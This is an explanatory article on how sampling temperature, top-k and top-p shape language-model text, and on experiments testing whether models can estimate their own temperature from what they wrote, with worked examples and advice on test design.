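# Inferring a language model's sampling temperature and decoding settings from its own text

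## How temperature and truncation shape generated text

A large language model writes by repeatedly computing a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. A separate program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Whoever runs the model can make the picking more or less random, mainly by setting a number called the temperature, which the model never receives. Can a model tell from a page of its own text how random the picking was, and can it tell better than any other person, program or model that reads the same page? The answer bears on whether language models can introspect, because the temperature is a fact about how the model itself was run, and an experimenter who sets it knows it exactly.

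### From scores to probabilities

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Given the text so far, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any number, positive or negative, so the softmax function converts them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, warns against describing this as predicting the best next word. The network outputs the full set of probabilities, and choosing a token from it is a separate decision with its own rules. Here, "inner distribution" means the probabilities the network produces, and "output distribution" means the probabilities used to choose a token after those rules are applied.

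Temperature, written T, divides every logit before the softmax. If u_i is the logit of token i, its probability becomes

p(i) = exp(u_i/T) / Σ exp(u_j/T)

where the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary. At T = 1 the division changes nothing.

In this example, the vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so A has a probability of 7.39/11.11, or about 0.67. The table gives the other values and the effects of two truncation rules and greedy decoding. Some rows do not add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.

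| Setting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| T = 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| T = 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| T = 1, top-k = 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| T = 1, top-p = 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Temperature changes the odds between tokens. The odds of A against B are exp((2 − 1)/T), which is 2.7 at T = 1, 7.4 at T = 0.5 and 1.6 at T = 2. Lowering the temperature therefore raises the odds of the higher-ranked token, and raising it brings the odds closer to even. The ranking A, B, C stays the same at every temperature above zero. As T approaches zero, A takes nearly all the probability, and as T grows without limit, the three tokens approach a third each.

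As temperature approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Most interfaces treat temperature 0 as greedy decoding, although a hosted model's output still varies somewhat from run to run.

### Cutting off the unlikely tokens

Every token in the vocabulary keeps some chance of appearing, however low the temperature. Aboulalaâ supposes that, with a real vocabulary, the implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. The chance of avoiding all of them over 500 tokens is then 0.97 to the power 500, or about one in four million. A single implausible token can derail the rest of the text because the network conditions every later token on it. Raising the temperature makes such tokens more likely. In the example, C's share doubles between T = 1 and T = 2.

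Truncation deals with the problem by removing unlikely tokens before the draw and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Top-k truncation keeps the k most likely tokens. With k = 2 in the example, it removes C and divides the probabilities of A and B by their sum, 0.91, which gives 0.73 and 0.27. Top-p truncation, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. With p = 0.9, it keeps the same two tokens, because A alone has a probability of 0.67 and A and B together have 0.91.

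Top-k and top-p keep the same tokens only by coincidence, because top-k always keeps a fixed number of tokens, while the number top-p keeps depends on how concentrated the model's probabilities are. After "The capital of France is", one or two tokens may reach a top-p threshold of 0.9, while top-k with k = 50 would keep dozens of bad candidates. After "The story begins with", hundreds of continuations are reasonable, and k = 50 would discard good ones. According to Aboulalaâ, this is why top-p has largely replaced top-k in practice, usually combined with a temperature.

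Decoding settings also include the choice of other methods, such as beam search, which tracks several partial texts and looks for the most probable complete one, and typical sampling, which keeps tokens whose improbability is close to the average for that position. Most work on recovering settings from text concerns temperature, top-k and top-p.

### The order of operations

A request that sets both a temperature and a top-p value is ambiguous unless the reader knows which the program applies first. Aboulalaâ gives the conventional order as temperature, top-k, top-p, then rescaling. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) present an algorithm for checking whether a provider runs a model as advertised, which instead truncates by top-k, then by top-p, and applies temperature last.

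For top-k on its own the order makes no difference. Temperature leaves the ranking alone, so the same k tokens survive either way, with the same odds between them. Top-p depends on the probabilities themselves, and those move with the temperature. Set T = 2 and p = 0.9 in the three-token example:

- If temperature comes first, the probabilities are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. A and B reach only 0.81, so C stays in and appears about one time in five.
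- If truncation comes first, it works on 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A and B reach 0.91, C goes, and the temperature then spreads the remaining two to 0.62 and 0.38.

Suppose someone sees only thousands of draws from this position, with A at 62%, B at 38% and C absent. They can infer the temperature from the odds of A against B, since 0.62/0.38 is about 1.6, the value for T = 2. The value of p is harder to infer because it depends on the order of the two steps. If truncation came first, any p above 0.67 and up to 0.91 would have kept exactly these two tokens. If temperature came first, the range runs from just above 0.51 to 0.81. A p of 0.9 is therefore possible only if truncation came first, and a p of 0.6 only if temperature did. Draws from other positions would narrow the range, but only within one assumed order, so a recovered top-p value means little unless the order is also known.

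A smaller ambiguity arises when top-k is followed by top-p, because a program may or may not rescale the probabilities between the two steps. With k = 2 and p = 0.7 at T = 1, rescaling after top-k raises A's probability from 0.67 to 0.73, so top-p keeps only A. If the program rescales only at the end, A stays at 0.67, which is below 0.7, so top-p keeps B too.

### When different settings give similar text

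Low temperature and tight truncation both push text towards the likely tokens, and over a short passage they can be impossible to tell apart. In the example, T = 1 with top-p = 0.6 leaves only A, because A's probability exceeds 0.6. A temperature of 0.2 with no truncation gives A a probability of 0.993. Over 100 positions like this one, the second setting has about a one-half chance of also producing only A.

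Low temperature and top-p truncation have visibly different effects where several tokens are almost equally likely. Suppose tokens A, B and C have logits 0.2, 0.1 and 0. At T = 0.2 their probabilities are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, so C still appears regularly. With top-p = 0.6 at T = 1, C never appears, and A and B have probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48. To tell the two settings apart, one has to look at such positions, and know or guess well which positions they were.

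With some decoding settings, the temperature can't be inferred from any amount of text. When top-k = 1, only the most likely token remains at each step, so temperature has no effect on the text. Top-p has the same effect at any position where the most likely token's probability is above the top-p value.

### Where the sampler sits

Temperature and truncation are applied outside the network. For each new token, the network compresses the text so far into a list of thousands of numbers and compares that list with a stored list for each token in the vocabulary. The results of these comparisons are the logits, and the network's computation for that step ends with them. The sampler, an ordinary piece of code, then applies the temperature and any truncation to the logits and draws a token. Aboulalaâ pictures the draw as a dart thrown at a line that the sampler has cut into pieces, one for each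 token, each as long as its token's probability. The logits determine the lengths before any adjustment, and the throw itself uses no information about language.

Many systems use a method that is quicker on graphics processors and gives exactly the same probabilities as the formula above. In the version that Karvonen and colleagues describe, the sampler adds random noise, multiplied by T, to each logit and takes the token with the highest total. The temperature therefore scales the noise instead of dividing the logits.

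The sampler then appends the chosen token to the text, and the network processes the longer text to produce the next set of logits. The network does not receive T, top-k or top-p as inputs. If the sampler draws B, the network's next computation is the same whether B was drawn at T = 0.5, where it had a 12% chance, or at T = 2, where it had a 31% chance. Unless someone writes the temperature into the prompt, its only trace is in which tokens were drawn, which limits what a model could infer about its settings beyond what its text shows.

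### Which hosted models still accept a temperature

Testing a model's judgement of its own temperature requires a model whose temperature the tester can change, and several leading providers have withdrawn that control. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) measured how far 205 models could count. They requested temperature 0 throughout, but 33 of the models offered no temperature control. Of these, 27 were from OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 family, which rejected the parameter. Five were Anthropic models from Claude Opus 4.7 onward, which either rejected or ignored it, and the last was a Google model that accepted but ignored it. A further 25 models took no random seed, the number that would let a tester repeat the same draws.

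OpenAI's restriction depends on reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from a request unless the effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so developers cannot set temperature on those two. OpenAI's instruction also covers log-probabilities, from which an outside reader could have calculated how likely each token was.

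Earlier OpenAI models are less consistent than the count of 27 suggests. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user who requested a temperature of 0.1 from gpt-5-nano got an error message that the model supports only the default value of 1. According to a post in another thread, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature if the request omits the reasoning effort, but GPT-5.5 does not, because their defaults differ. A tester should therefore record the effort setting along with the temperature.

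Anthropic's migration guide states that any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k value produces an error on Claude Opus 5, as on Opus 4.7. Anthropic documents the same behaviour for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) add Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, to the models on which these parameters can cause an error. In August, Anthropic removed all three parameters from the message functions of its Python library.

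Some older Claude models remain usable, with complications. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic scheduled for retirement at the end of November 2026, accepted a temperature or a top-p value but not both in one request, so nobody could study the two together on that model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts the sampling parameters, but since 3 November Anthropic has cautioned that the model's text may lack the company's watermark when a request sets any of them to a non-default value. Sonnet 4.6 texts generated at default and non-default temperatures may therefore differ in watermarking as well as randomness, and a program that can detect the watermark might tell them apart without measuring randomness.

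Dai and Fan list Claude Opus 5 as ignoring the temperature, although Anthropic's guide specifies an error. The mismatch may come from how requests are routed. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests on to many providers, drops temperature, top-p and top-k instead of returning an error, according to its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* and, for Claude Sonnet 5, its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

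A silently ignored setting is worse for a tester than an error, because someone who asks for texts at T = 0.5 and T = 2 through such a route receives two batches from the same unknown setting and will then mark the model wrong for failing to tell them apart. The tester can check for this by sending the same short prompt, one with a few plausible one-token answers, a hundred times at each temperature and counting the replies. If the answers had the logits of the three-token example, A should come up about 87 times at T = 0.5 and about 51 times at T = 2. Nearly equal counts would mean that the temperature setting probably has no effect. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, avoid this problem because the tester runs the sampler and can read its settings and order of operations in the code.

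## Asking a model what temperature produced its text

The test requires a model with a working temperature control. The tester has the model write a text at a known temperature, asks it to estimate the temperature from that text, and compares this self-estimate with the setting. One correct answer proves little, since random guessing between "high" and "low" is right half the time. The tester therefore repeats this over many texts and several temperatures, and checks whether the self-estimates rise and fall with the setting.

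### Finding a prompt that works

Models do not readily answer when asked what temperature produced their text. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) tried a series of prompts on Google's Gemini Pro 1.0, which accepted temperatures from 0 to 2 with a default of 1. They treated 0.5 as a low temperature and 1.5 as a high one. They chose Gemini Pro 1.0 over the newer Gemini Pro 1.5 because the older model's text varied more across the temperature range.

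They first asked the model, at its default temperature, to estimate its sampling temperature. It usually answered that it had none. In the reply they print, the model describes temperature as a setting of "traditional language models" but does not count itself as one. Some other replies confused sampling temperature with body temperature.

They then told the model that it was a language model with a sampling temperature, and asked whether the current value was high or low. At T = 0.5 the model listed the usual signs of each, such as predictable wording for low and surprising wording for high, and answered that its recent responses suggested a relatively low temperature. This was correct, but the model seems to have had no recent responses to go by, only the list it had just written. A model that answers "low" whatever the setting would also have been right. At T = 1.5 the same prompt produced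 no verdict. The model again denied having a temperature as such and digressed about "shadow parameters".

The prompt that worked had the model write a short sentence about elephants, then a short paragraph on whether the temperature was high or low given that sentence, and finally the single word HIGH or LOW. At T = 0.5 the model wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth", called this simple and factual, and answered LOW. At T = 1.5 it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents", noted the unconventional imagery, and answered HIGH. Comșa and Shanahan count such answers as introspection in a minimal sense, because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the answer.

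They offered these exchanges as illustrations and did not measure accuracy. Their appendix includes ten more high-temperature responses, eight of which end in HIGH. Eight in ten is not a success rate, because they chose the samples to show how much the responses vary and deliberately included two wrong verdicts.

The extra samples help show what the model bases its verdicts on. One high-temperature sentence, "Powerful matriarchs lead herds of exceptionally intelligent elephants across vast ancestral lands", could have come from almost any setting. The reflection after it becomes well over a hundred unconnected words before ending in HIGH, so the model may have based its verdict on the incoherent reflection and not on the sentence. In one of the wrong verdicts, the model judged "All montane african elephants prefer the grassland ecobiome" LOW because it was short and simple, and a human reader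 might well have agreed.

A single sentence is also very little evidence. It has perhaps a dozen tokens, and at many positions one token is so likely that the model would probably produce it at any temperature in the range. The sentence about the largest land animals appears again, word for word, in another low-temperature sample. Asking for a longer text would give a tester a better measure of accuracy.

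### One response or two turns

Comșa and Shanahan kept the sentence and the judgement about it in one response because of a philosophical worry about authorship. Between turns of a conversation, a model retains only the text so far, and a different model given that text would continue as if it had written it. A judgement about an earlier turn might therefore come from something other than the author. Using a single response makes it more plausible to speak of one author, though they say this only partly answers the worry.

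Even when the text and the model's judgment of it appear in a single response, the model may not have written the text. Kind (2025), in *Raising the Bar for LLM Introspection*, imagines an experimenter who sets a high temperature but types the plain elephant sentence and the reflection on it into the model's response, so that the model generates only the last word. The model would wrongly answer LOW. Kind did not run this experiment, but the prediction is hard to doubt, because the temperature setting would have left no trace in the text available to the model.

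Generating the text and the verdict in a single response also distorts the measured accuracy, because the sampler applies the test temperature to both. Suppose that after reading its own sentence, the model gives the right verdict a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.2, or odds of 4 to 1, whatever the true setting. At T = 0.5 the sampler squares the odds to 16 to 1, and the right word comes out 94% of the time. At T = 1.5 they shrink to about 2.5 to 1, and it comes out 72% of the time. The model would seem better at recognising low temperatures than high ones, although its judgement was equally good at both. In practice the gap would be wider, because a high temperature also makes words other than HIGH and LOW more likely.

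With two turns, the tester can generate the text at the test temperature and then ask for the judgement at a fixed one. At T = 0 the model gives its most likely answer, which hides how probable that answer was. If LOW has a probability of 0.55 after one text and 0.9 after another, the answer at T = 0 is LOW both times. If the tester instead asks for each judgement 20 times at T = 1, LOW should come up about 11 times for the first text and 18 for the second. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025), which repeated the elephant test on four newer models, used T = 0 when asking models to judge finished sentences. The experiment described next used T = 1.

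Setting T = 0 does not make a hosted model's judgements repeatable either. Dai and Fan ran their counting test five times on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature 0. All five runs gave the same outcome, right or wrong, at 83% of the sequence lengths they had in common, compared with about 87% expected from independent draws. Asking the model more than once is worthwhile at any judgement temperature.

Two turns are better for measuring accuracy, but a single response suits someone who cares, as Comșa and Shanahan do, about whether one continuous process both wrote and judged the text.

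### A test with 200 stories

The best numbers for a two-turn test come from an informal experiment that Lovre Pesut described in a forum comment. Pesut had gpt-4-0613, a June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, write 200 stories, each at a temperature drawn at random between 0.5 and 1.5. After each story, the model had to guess the temperature as a number. Pesut sampled the guesses at T = 1 to preserve any spread in the model's answers.

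The correlation between the true temperatures and the guesses was about 0.62. With 200 stories, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.70, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But the guesses account for only about 38% of the variation in temperature (0.62 squared), so any single guess is unreliable.

Pesut also calculated how often the guesses put two stories in the right order. They did so for 73% of random pairs, compared with 50% by chance, and for 83% of pairs whose temperatures differed by more than 0.3. If the temperatures were spread evenly over the range, about half of all pairs differed by that much, so the model ordered the closer pairs correctly only about 63% of the time.

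All these figures depend on the temperature range, which Pesut deliberately made narrower than the 0 to 2 that OpenAI's interface allowed. Below 0.5, the stories were all much like the one at temperature 0, so the model had almost nothing to distinguish them by and the task would have been nearly impossible. Above 1.5, the model very often lost coherence, which would have made the task trivial for some stories. One that Pesut generated at 1.6 opens in a charming country ringed by rivers and soon turns into scraps of code and several languages.

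*Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026), which is about calculating a temperature from a text, also reports that different low settings produce identical output, so no method can tell them apart from the text alone. The highest usable temperature varies between models. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) compares the accuracy of thirteen open-weight models as temperature rises and finds that it collapses in only some of them. A range that suits one model may therefore be too easy or too hard for another. Before the test, the tester should generate a few texts at each step of 0.1 or 0.2 to find the lowest temperature at which they start to differ and the highest at which they still make sense. The test temperatures should then be chosen from between those two.

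Pesut did not explain to the model what temperature was. When asked, the model could define the term, and it gave 0.8 as an example of a high value and 0.2 as an example of a low one. It therefore had the right kind of knowledge, but a model working from those examples might well guess too low on a range that runs up to 1.5.

Pesut had meant to compare GPT-4's performance with people's but never did. The experiment shows that the stories carried information about the temperature and that GPT-4 could use some of it, but not whether GPT-4 used it better than a person reading the same stories would have.

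### HIGH or LOW, a number, or a pair

Comșa and Shanahan asked the model to answer HIGH or LOW because the permitted temperatures differ between models and providers, so the same number can be high for one and moderate for another. These labels avoid that problem but leave the boundary between high and low undefined. If a model treats 0.8 as high, it will label a text generated at T = 0.9 HIGH, and a tester who set the boundary at 1 will score that answer as wrong.

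A number carries more information, and how much credit it earns depends heavily on the method of scoring. In this invented example, a model guesses the temperature of five texts:

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Text 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True temperature | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Guess | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The correlation is high, at 0.84. The guesses are in the right order for seven of the ten possible pairs and tied for the other three, which gives 85% if each tie counts as half, as Pesut counted them. But the guesses miss by 0.30 on average, hardly better than the average error of 0.32 that the model would have had by answering 1.0 every time. If the tester converts the guesses into HIGH and LOW with a boundary at 1, all five are LOW, and only three are correct.

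The scores disagree because the model ranks the texts fairly well but guesses temperatures that are too low. This lowers its scores on average error and on classification at a fixed boundary, but doesn't affect correlation or pair ordering. Ordering matters more for testing whether the model can detect randomness in its text at all, because low guesses may only mean that it learned about temperature from examples with smaller numbers. When the goal is to recover the actual setting, the average error is also worth reporting, alongside the error of the best constant guess.

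Pesut came to prefer a third format, and in a repeat of the experiment would drop the numbers, show the model two stories and ask which came from the higher temperature. The answer is right or wrong, chance is exactly 50%, and the model doesn't need a scale or a boundary. Pesut derived the 73% from separate numerical guesses instead, and a model that could see both stories at once might do better.

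Pairs have their own problems. A model may favour whichever text comes first, so the tester should present every pair in both orders and count how often the answer flips. The two texts must also answer the same prompt, or the model may simply pick the one with the odder topic. And since at least one of the texts has to come from another run, the model is comparing two documents, as any other reader could, rather than reflecting on what it has just written. Pairs are therefore a good way to measure skill at reading temperature from text, but they don't suit anyone who, like Comșa and Shanahan, wants a single continuous response.

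### How failure shows

The easiest failure to spot is when a model answers that it has no temperature. The model hasn't judged its text at all, so the tester should change the prompt before drawing any conclusion.

A model's tendency to default to one answer is easier to miss. Suppose a tester uses 50 texts from T = 0.5 and 50 from T = 1.5, and the model answers LOW to 48 of the low-temperature texts and 42 of the high-temperature ones. It has labelled 96% of the low-temperature texts correctly, but it has also called 84% of the high-temperature texts LOW, so its overall score is 56%. The gap of 12 percentage points between the two rates of LOW is more informative than the 96%, so the tester should report the results for each temperature separately and use equal numbers of texts.

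When asked for a number, models tend to default to a particular round value. Pesut noticed that GPT-4 often gave round numbers, so the scoring had to allow for ties. If a histogram shows that most of the guesses fall on one or two values, the tester can ask for each judgement several times at T = 1 and average the answers, which recovers some of the differences that rounding hides.

In single-response tests, high temperatures degrade the model's judgement as well as its text. Some of the Gemini reflections at T = 1.5 are unreadable, and a garbled response may contain no verdict. Low-temperature responses can also lack a usable answer. One sample at T = 0.5 describes the temperature as relatively low but omits the final word that the prompt asked for.

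The tester has to decide in advance what to do with such responses. Song and colleagues excluded any that lacked a valid HIGH or LOW. This can considerably overstate the model's accuracy if most of the missing verdicts come from high temperatures. Suppose that, of 50 high-temperature responses, 24 end in HIGH, 6 in LOW and 20 in neither. Accuracy on these responses is 80% if the tester discards the 20, and 48% if the tester counts them as errors. Reporting both figures, with the number discarded at each temperature, shows how much the choice matters.

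A model can also judge the temperature correctly but give reasons that do not support its answer. One Gemini response at T = 1.5 calls the wording of its sentence fairly unambiguous, then judges the temperature HIGH. Scoring only the last word gives this response full credit. Someone has to read a sample of the reflections to notice such cases, which is slow, and even then the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer.

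### Newer models, and top-k and top-p

No one appears to have published a self-estimate test on a model released in 2026. Two introspection papers from that autumn, *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) and *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), still rely on Comșa and Shanahan's paper and the 2025 replication by Song and colleagues when they discuss temperature judgements. The newest models in that replication were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Current models are far more capable and were presumably trained on much more text about language models, so the old results are a weak guide to how they would perform.

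Providers' restrictions on temperature explain part of the gap, but some fairly recent models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, could be tested. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026), a study of physics questions, reports running Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 at T = 0.7, with reasoning switched off for GPT-5.2. Dai and Fan found that a later Google model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, ignores the setting.

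*HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of false statements in long conversations, quotes Google's strong recommendation to leave Gemini 3's temperature at 1.0, because the model's reasoning is optimised for that value. If Gemini 3 wrote a text and misjudged its temperature in a single response at T = 1.5, the tester could not tell whether the model had failed to recognise the temperature or whether the temperature had impaired its reasoning. Having the model write the text in one turn and judge it in a second turn at T = 1.0 would avoid this problem.

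Reasoning models complicate this further because they can draft, reject and polish a sentence before giving the visible answer, so the sentence the tester sees may no longer be a plain draw from the sampler. The tester may not be able to see that reasoning either. On Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, developers cannot turn reasoning off, and its text comes back empty by default. If a model allows it, the tester can turn reasoning off while the model writes the text, so that the settings affect the text more directly, and then allow any amount of reasoning when the model judges the temperature.

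Nobody seems to have published a test of whether models, old or new, can estimate their own top-k or top-p. The same three steps would work here. A tester could hold the temperature at 1, generate half the texts with top-p = 0.5 and half with no truncation, then show the model pairs and ask which text came from the tighter setting. It would also be useful to ask whether the temperature of each text was HIGH or LOW. Tight truncation can make text look as if it was sampled at a low temperature, so a model that reads its text sensibly should wrongly answer LOW for the truncated texts. For the same reason, a tester interested only in temperature should turn truncation off, or at least keep it fixed and report it.

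## Testing self-estimates against misleading prompts and other models

A model can estimate its temperature correctly for the wrong reason. If it answers HIGH after any strange sentence, it will often be right, because high temperatures produce strange sentences. But it will also answer HIGH when the user asked for something strange. A tester can check for this by requesting both strange and plain sentences at every temperature and seeing whether the answers change with the temperature or with the request.

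A model's estimates may follow the temperature only because any reader could infer it from the text. To find out whether the model that wrote the text has an advantage, the tester has to show the same text to other models and compare their accuracy with the writer's. Song and colleagues ran both this check and the one with misleading prompts in August 2025, and the models did badly on both. The work later appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

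### Factual, neutral and crazy sentences

In Study 1, Song and colleagues varied the style and topic of the single-response elephant prompt. They asked for a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (fish-like creatures from the Warcraft games). The topic, like the style, could mislead a judge, since a sentence about murlocs is likely to contain odd words even at T = 0.

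The experiment covered GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model was run three times on every combination of three styles, three topics and 21 temperatures (0 to 2 in steps of 0.1), giving 567 responses per model and 2,268 in all.

The models generally answered HIGH if the prompt had requested a crazy sentence and LOW if it had requested a factual one, almost regardless of the temperature.

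Style can be reasonable evidence of temperature. Suppose that, when no style is requested, a model writes a crazy sentence 30% of the time at a high temperature and 5% of the time at a low one. A crazy sentence then favours HIGH by 6 to 1. But if the user has asked for a crazy sentence, the model will write one nearly every time at either temperature, so the craziness is almost no evidence of the setting. The models did not correct for this, even though the request was in their context.

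Study 1 shows that a request can easily override the temperature's influence on the sentence. Comșa and Shanahan based their case for introspection on that influence. Creativity is a weak sign of temperature even without a misleading request. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that temperature correlated weakly with the novelty of a model's writing and moderately with its incoherence, and had no relationship with how typical the writing was.

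A judge would therefore do better to look for broken text than for imaginative content. One of the Gemini samples at T = 1.5 begins "Anelephant can eathundreds of pounds". Its subject is ordinary, but it is missing spaces, an error that few requests for a crazy sentence would produce.

### Why answering from style scores 50%

The study's design ensures that a judge gains nothing by following the requested style. Each style has 54 responses per model at each end of the temperature range, 0 to 0.5 and 1.5 to 2 (six temperatures, three topics and three runs). The table shows the score on these responses of a judge that looks only at style. Its answer to neutral sentences is arbitrary, and HIGH would give the same total.

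| Requested style | Low-temperature sentences | High-temperature sentences | Judge's answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 54 | 54 | LOW | 54 of 108 |
| Neutral | 54 | 54 | LOW | 54 of 108 |
| Crazy | 54 | 54 | HIGH | 54 of 108 |
| All | 162 | 162 | | 162 of 324 |

With equal numbers of texts at each end, accuracy depends only on how much more often the judge answers HIGH to the high-temperature texts:

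accuracy = 1/2 + (H_high − H_low)/2

Here H_high is the share of high-temperature texts that the judge calls HIGH, and H_low is the share of low-temperature texts that it calls HIGH. Style raises or lowers both shares together, so it cancels out in their difference.

The balance is essential because the same judge would score 100% if a tester happened to collect crazy sentences at high temperatures and factual ones at low temperatures.

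Anyone running this check should report the effect of style next to the effect of temperature, because accuracy alone doesn't explain a failure. In this invented example, the figures are the percentages of texts that a model calls HIGH:

| Requested style | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 4% | 10% |
| Neutral | 20% | 34% |
| Crazy | 88% | 96% |

Averaged over the three styles, moving from low to high temperature raises the share of HIGH answers by about 9 percentage points, while moving from factual to crazy raises it by 85. This breakdown shows that the model consistently judges temperature by style, which is the wrong rule, and may also be slightly sensitive to temperature itself. Accuracy alone, at about 55%, would not distinguish this from nearly random guessing.

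### The author against other judges

Study 2 used sentences generated at low (T ≤ 0.5) and high (T ≥ 1.5) temperatures and compared three ways of judging them. In self-reflection, the model wrote and judged its sentence in the same response. In the second, the same model judged the finished sentence separately, and in the third, a different model judged it.

Including the same model as a fresh judge helps show where any advantage comes from. If self-reflection had beaten the fresh judgement, the advantage would have come from having just written the sentence. If both had beaten the different models, the more likely explanation would have been that a model knows its own habits and can apply that knowledge to any of its own text.

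Neither pattern appeared. Accuracy was no better than chance, and self-reflection had no advantage over the other judges.

The number of sentences limits what that result can rule out. If all 324 from one model were usable, a judge who guessed at random would score between about 45% and 55% in 95% of such tests. An accuracy of 70% would therefore be easy to distinguish from guessing, but 54% would not. The number of independent sentences is probably smaller than 324, because three runs of the same request at T = 0 may well produce the same sentence.

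*In-Context Neurofeedback* describes the outcome differently, stating that a different model, given the prompt and the text, "can infer the temperature". But the judges scored at chance, and the study found that neither they nor the model that wrote the sentences could reliably infer the temperature from them. If the judges had inferred it well and the author had done no better, the study would have shown that the text gives everyone the same information.

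The tie at chance is good evidence against these four models having a strong, direct sense of their temperature that does not depend on the text, at least one that this prompt could bring out. A model with such a sense would have scored well above 50%, even on sentences from which other models could not infer the temperature.

The tie is much weaker evidence about whether a model reads its own text better than other models do, because that skill can show only if the text contains a usable signal. A model might have an advantage on long texts and still tie with the others on single sentences.

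### Uneven conditions

The judges in Study 2 answered at different temperatures. Each model reflected on its own sentence at the temperature that had produced it, while the other judges answered at T = 0. A model that always gives the right verdict a probability of 0.8 would be correct every time at T = 0, but only about 83% of the time on average when reflecting at T = 0.5 and T = 1.5, even though its underlying judgement is the same.

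This could have hidden a modest advantage for the author, but it can't explain why the judges at T = 0 scored at chance, since no sampling noise affected their verdicts. A fair comparison would use the same temperature for every judge, or use the probabilities of HIGH and LOW directly where a provider reveals them.

The model that wrote the sentence had another advantage over the other judges, which saw only the sentence. At high temperatures its own reflection was garbled, and it could use this as a clue to the temperature. Even so, self-reflection did not outperform the other judges.

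Song and colleagues excluded responses without a valid HIGH or LOW, which probably removed more high-temperature sentences than low-temperature ones. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), models rated emotions on a numerical scale. At higher temperatures they more often broke the required answer format and added irrelevant text, but their ratings stayed largely stable. At T = 2.0 some models' output was complete gibberish, and the researchers lowered the temperature to 1 for Phi, Mistral and Qwen.

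Dropping those responses may remove the easiest cases along with the unusable ones. Suppose that 40 of 100 high-temperature responses never reach a verdict, and that 30 of those 40 open with a visibly garbled sentence. A judge that answers HIGH to garbled sentences and guesses on the rest would get 65 of the 100 right. It would get only half of the remaining 60 right, because in those the sampler happened to draw sensible words. A tester who uses two turns can avoid this by giving every judge all the sentences, including the garbled ones.

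Comșa and Shanahan list the Gemini 2.5 models among those that can reason before they answer. If reasoning was on, Gemini 2.5 Flash's sentences may have shown less of the sampler's randomness.

### Why GPT-4 did better with stories

The chance-level result is hard to reconcile with Pesut's test on 200 stories, in which GPT-4 correctly ordered 83% of pairs whose temperatures differed by more than 0.3. The low- and high-temperature sentences in Study 2 differed by at least 1.0, so they should have been easier to tell apart.

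Length probably explains much of the difference. Suppose a judge that sees one sentence can tell which end of the range it came from 56% of the time. If a story has 25 sentences and each adds independent evidence of the same strength, a judge that combines them would be right about 77% of the time, assuming the evidence follows a normal distribution. Given one story from each end, it would order them correctly about 86% of the time. But a test with 324 single sentences would distinguish 56% accuracy from chance only a little more than half the time. A near-chance score on sentences and a good score on stories can therefore come from the same ability.

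Sentences in a real story are not independent, but that may increase the effect of length, because a story has more places where one implausible token can disrupt everything after it.

Modern chat models also leave the sampler few real choices in a short text. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures this with a "branching factor", roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty as the model's actual probabilities. Alignment tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, typically divides the branching factor by two to five. At the first positions of a response, it can fall tenfold, from 12 to 1.2.

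A branching factor of 1.2 could mean one token with a probability of about 95.5% and a single alternative with 4.5%. The more likely token's probability rises to 99.8% at T = 0.5 and falls to 88% at T = 1.5. Over a sentence with 12 such positions, the model would produce the most likely version word for word 97% of the time at T = 0.5 and 23% of the time at T = 1.5, and nobody could recognise those 23% as high-temperature sentences.

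A reader who knew the most likely version of the sentence, and answered HIGH to anything else, could still be right 87% of the time. Without that knowledge, a reader would often see an ordinary sentence about elephants and have no reason to suspect that the sampler had picked less likely words. The calculation is greatly simplified, because a real vocabulary has thousands of unlikely tokens that gain probability as the temperature rises, but it shows that a short sentence can contain evidence of the temperature that an ordinary reading misses.

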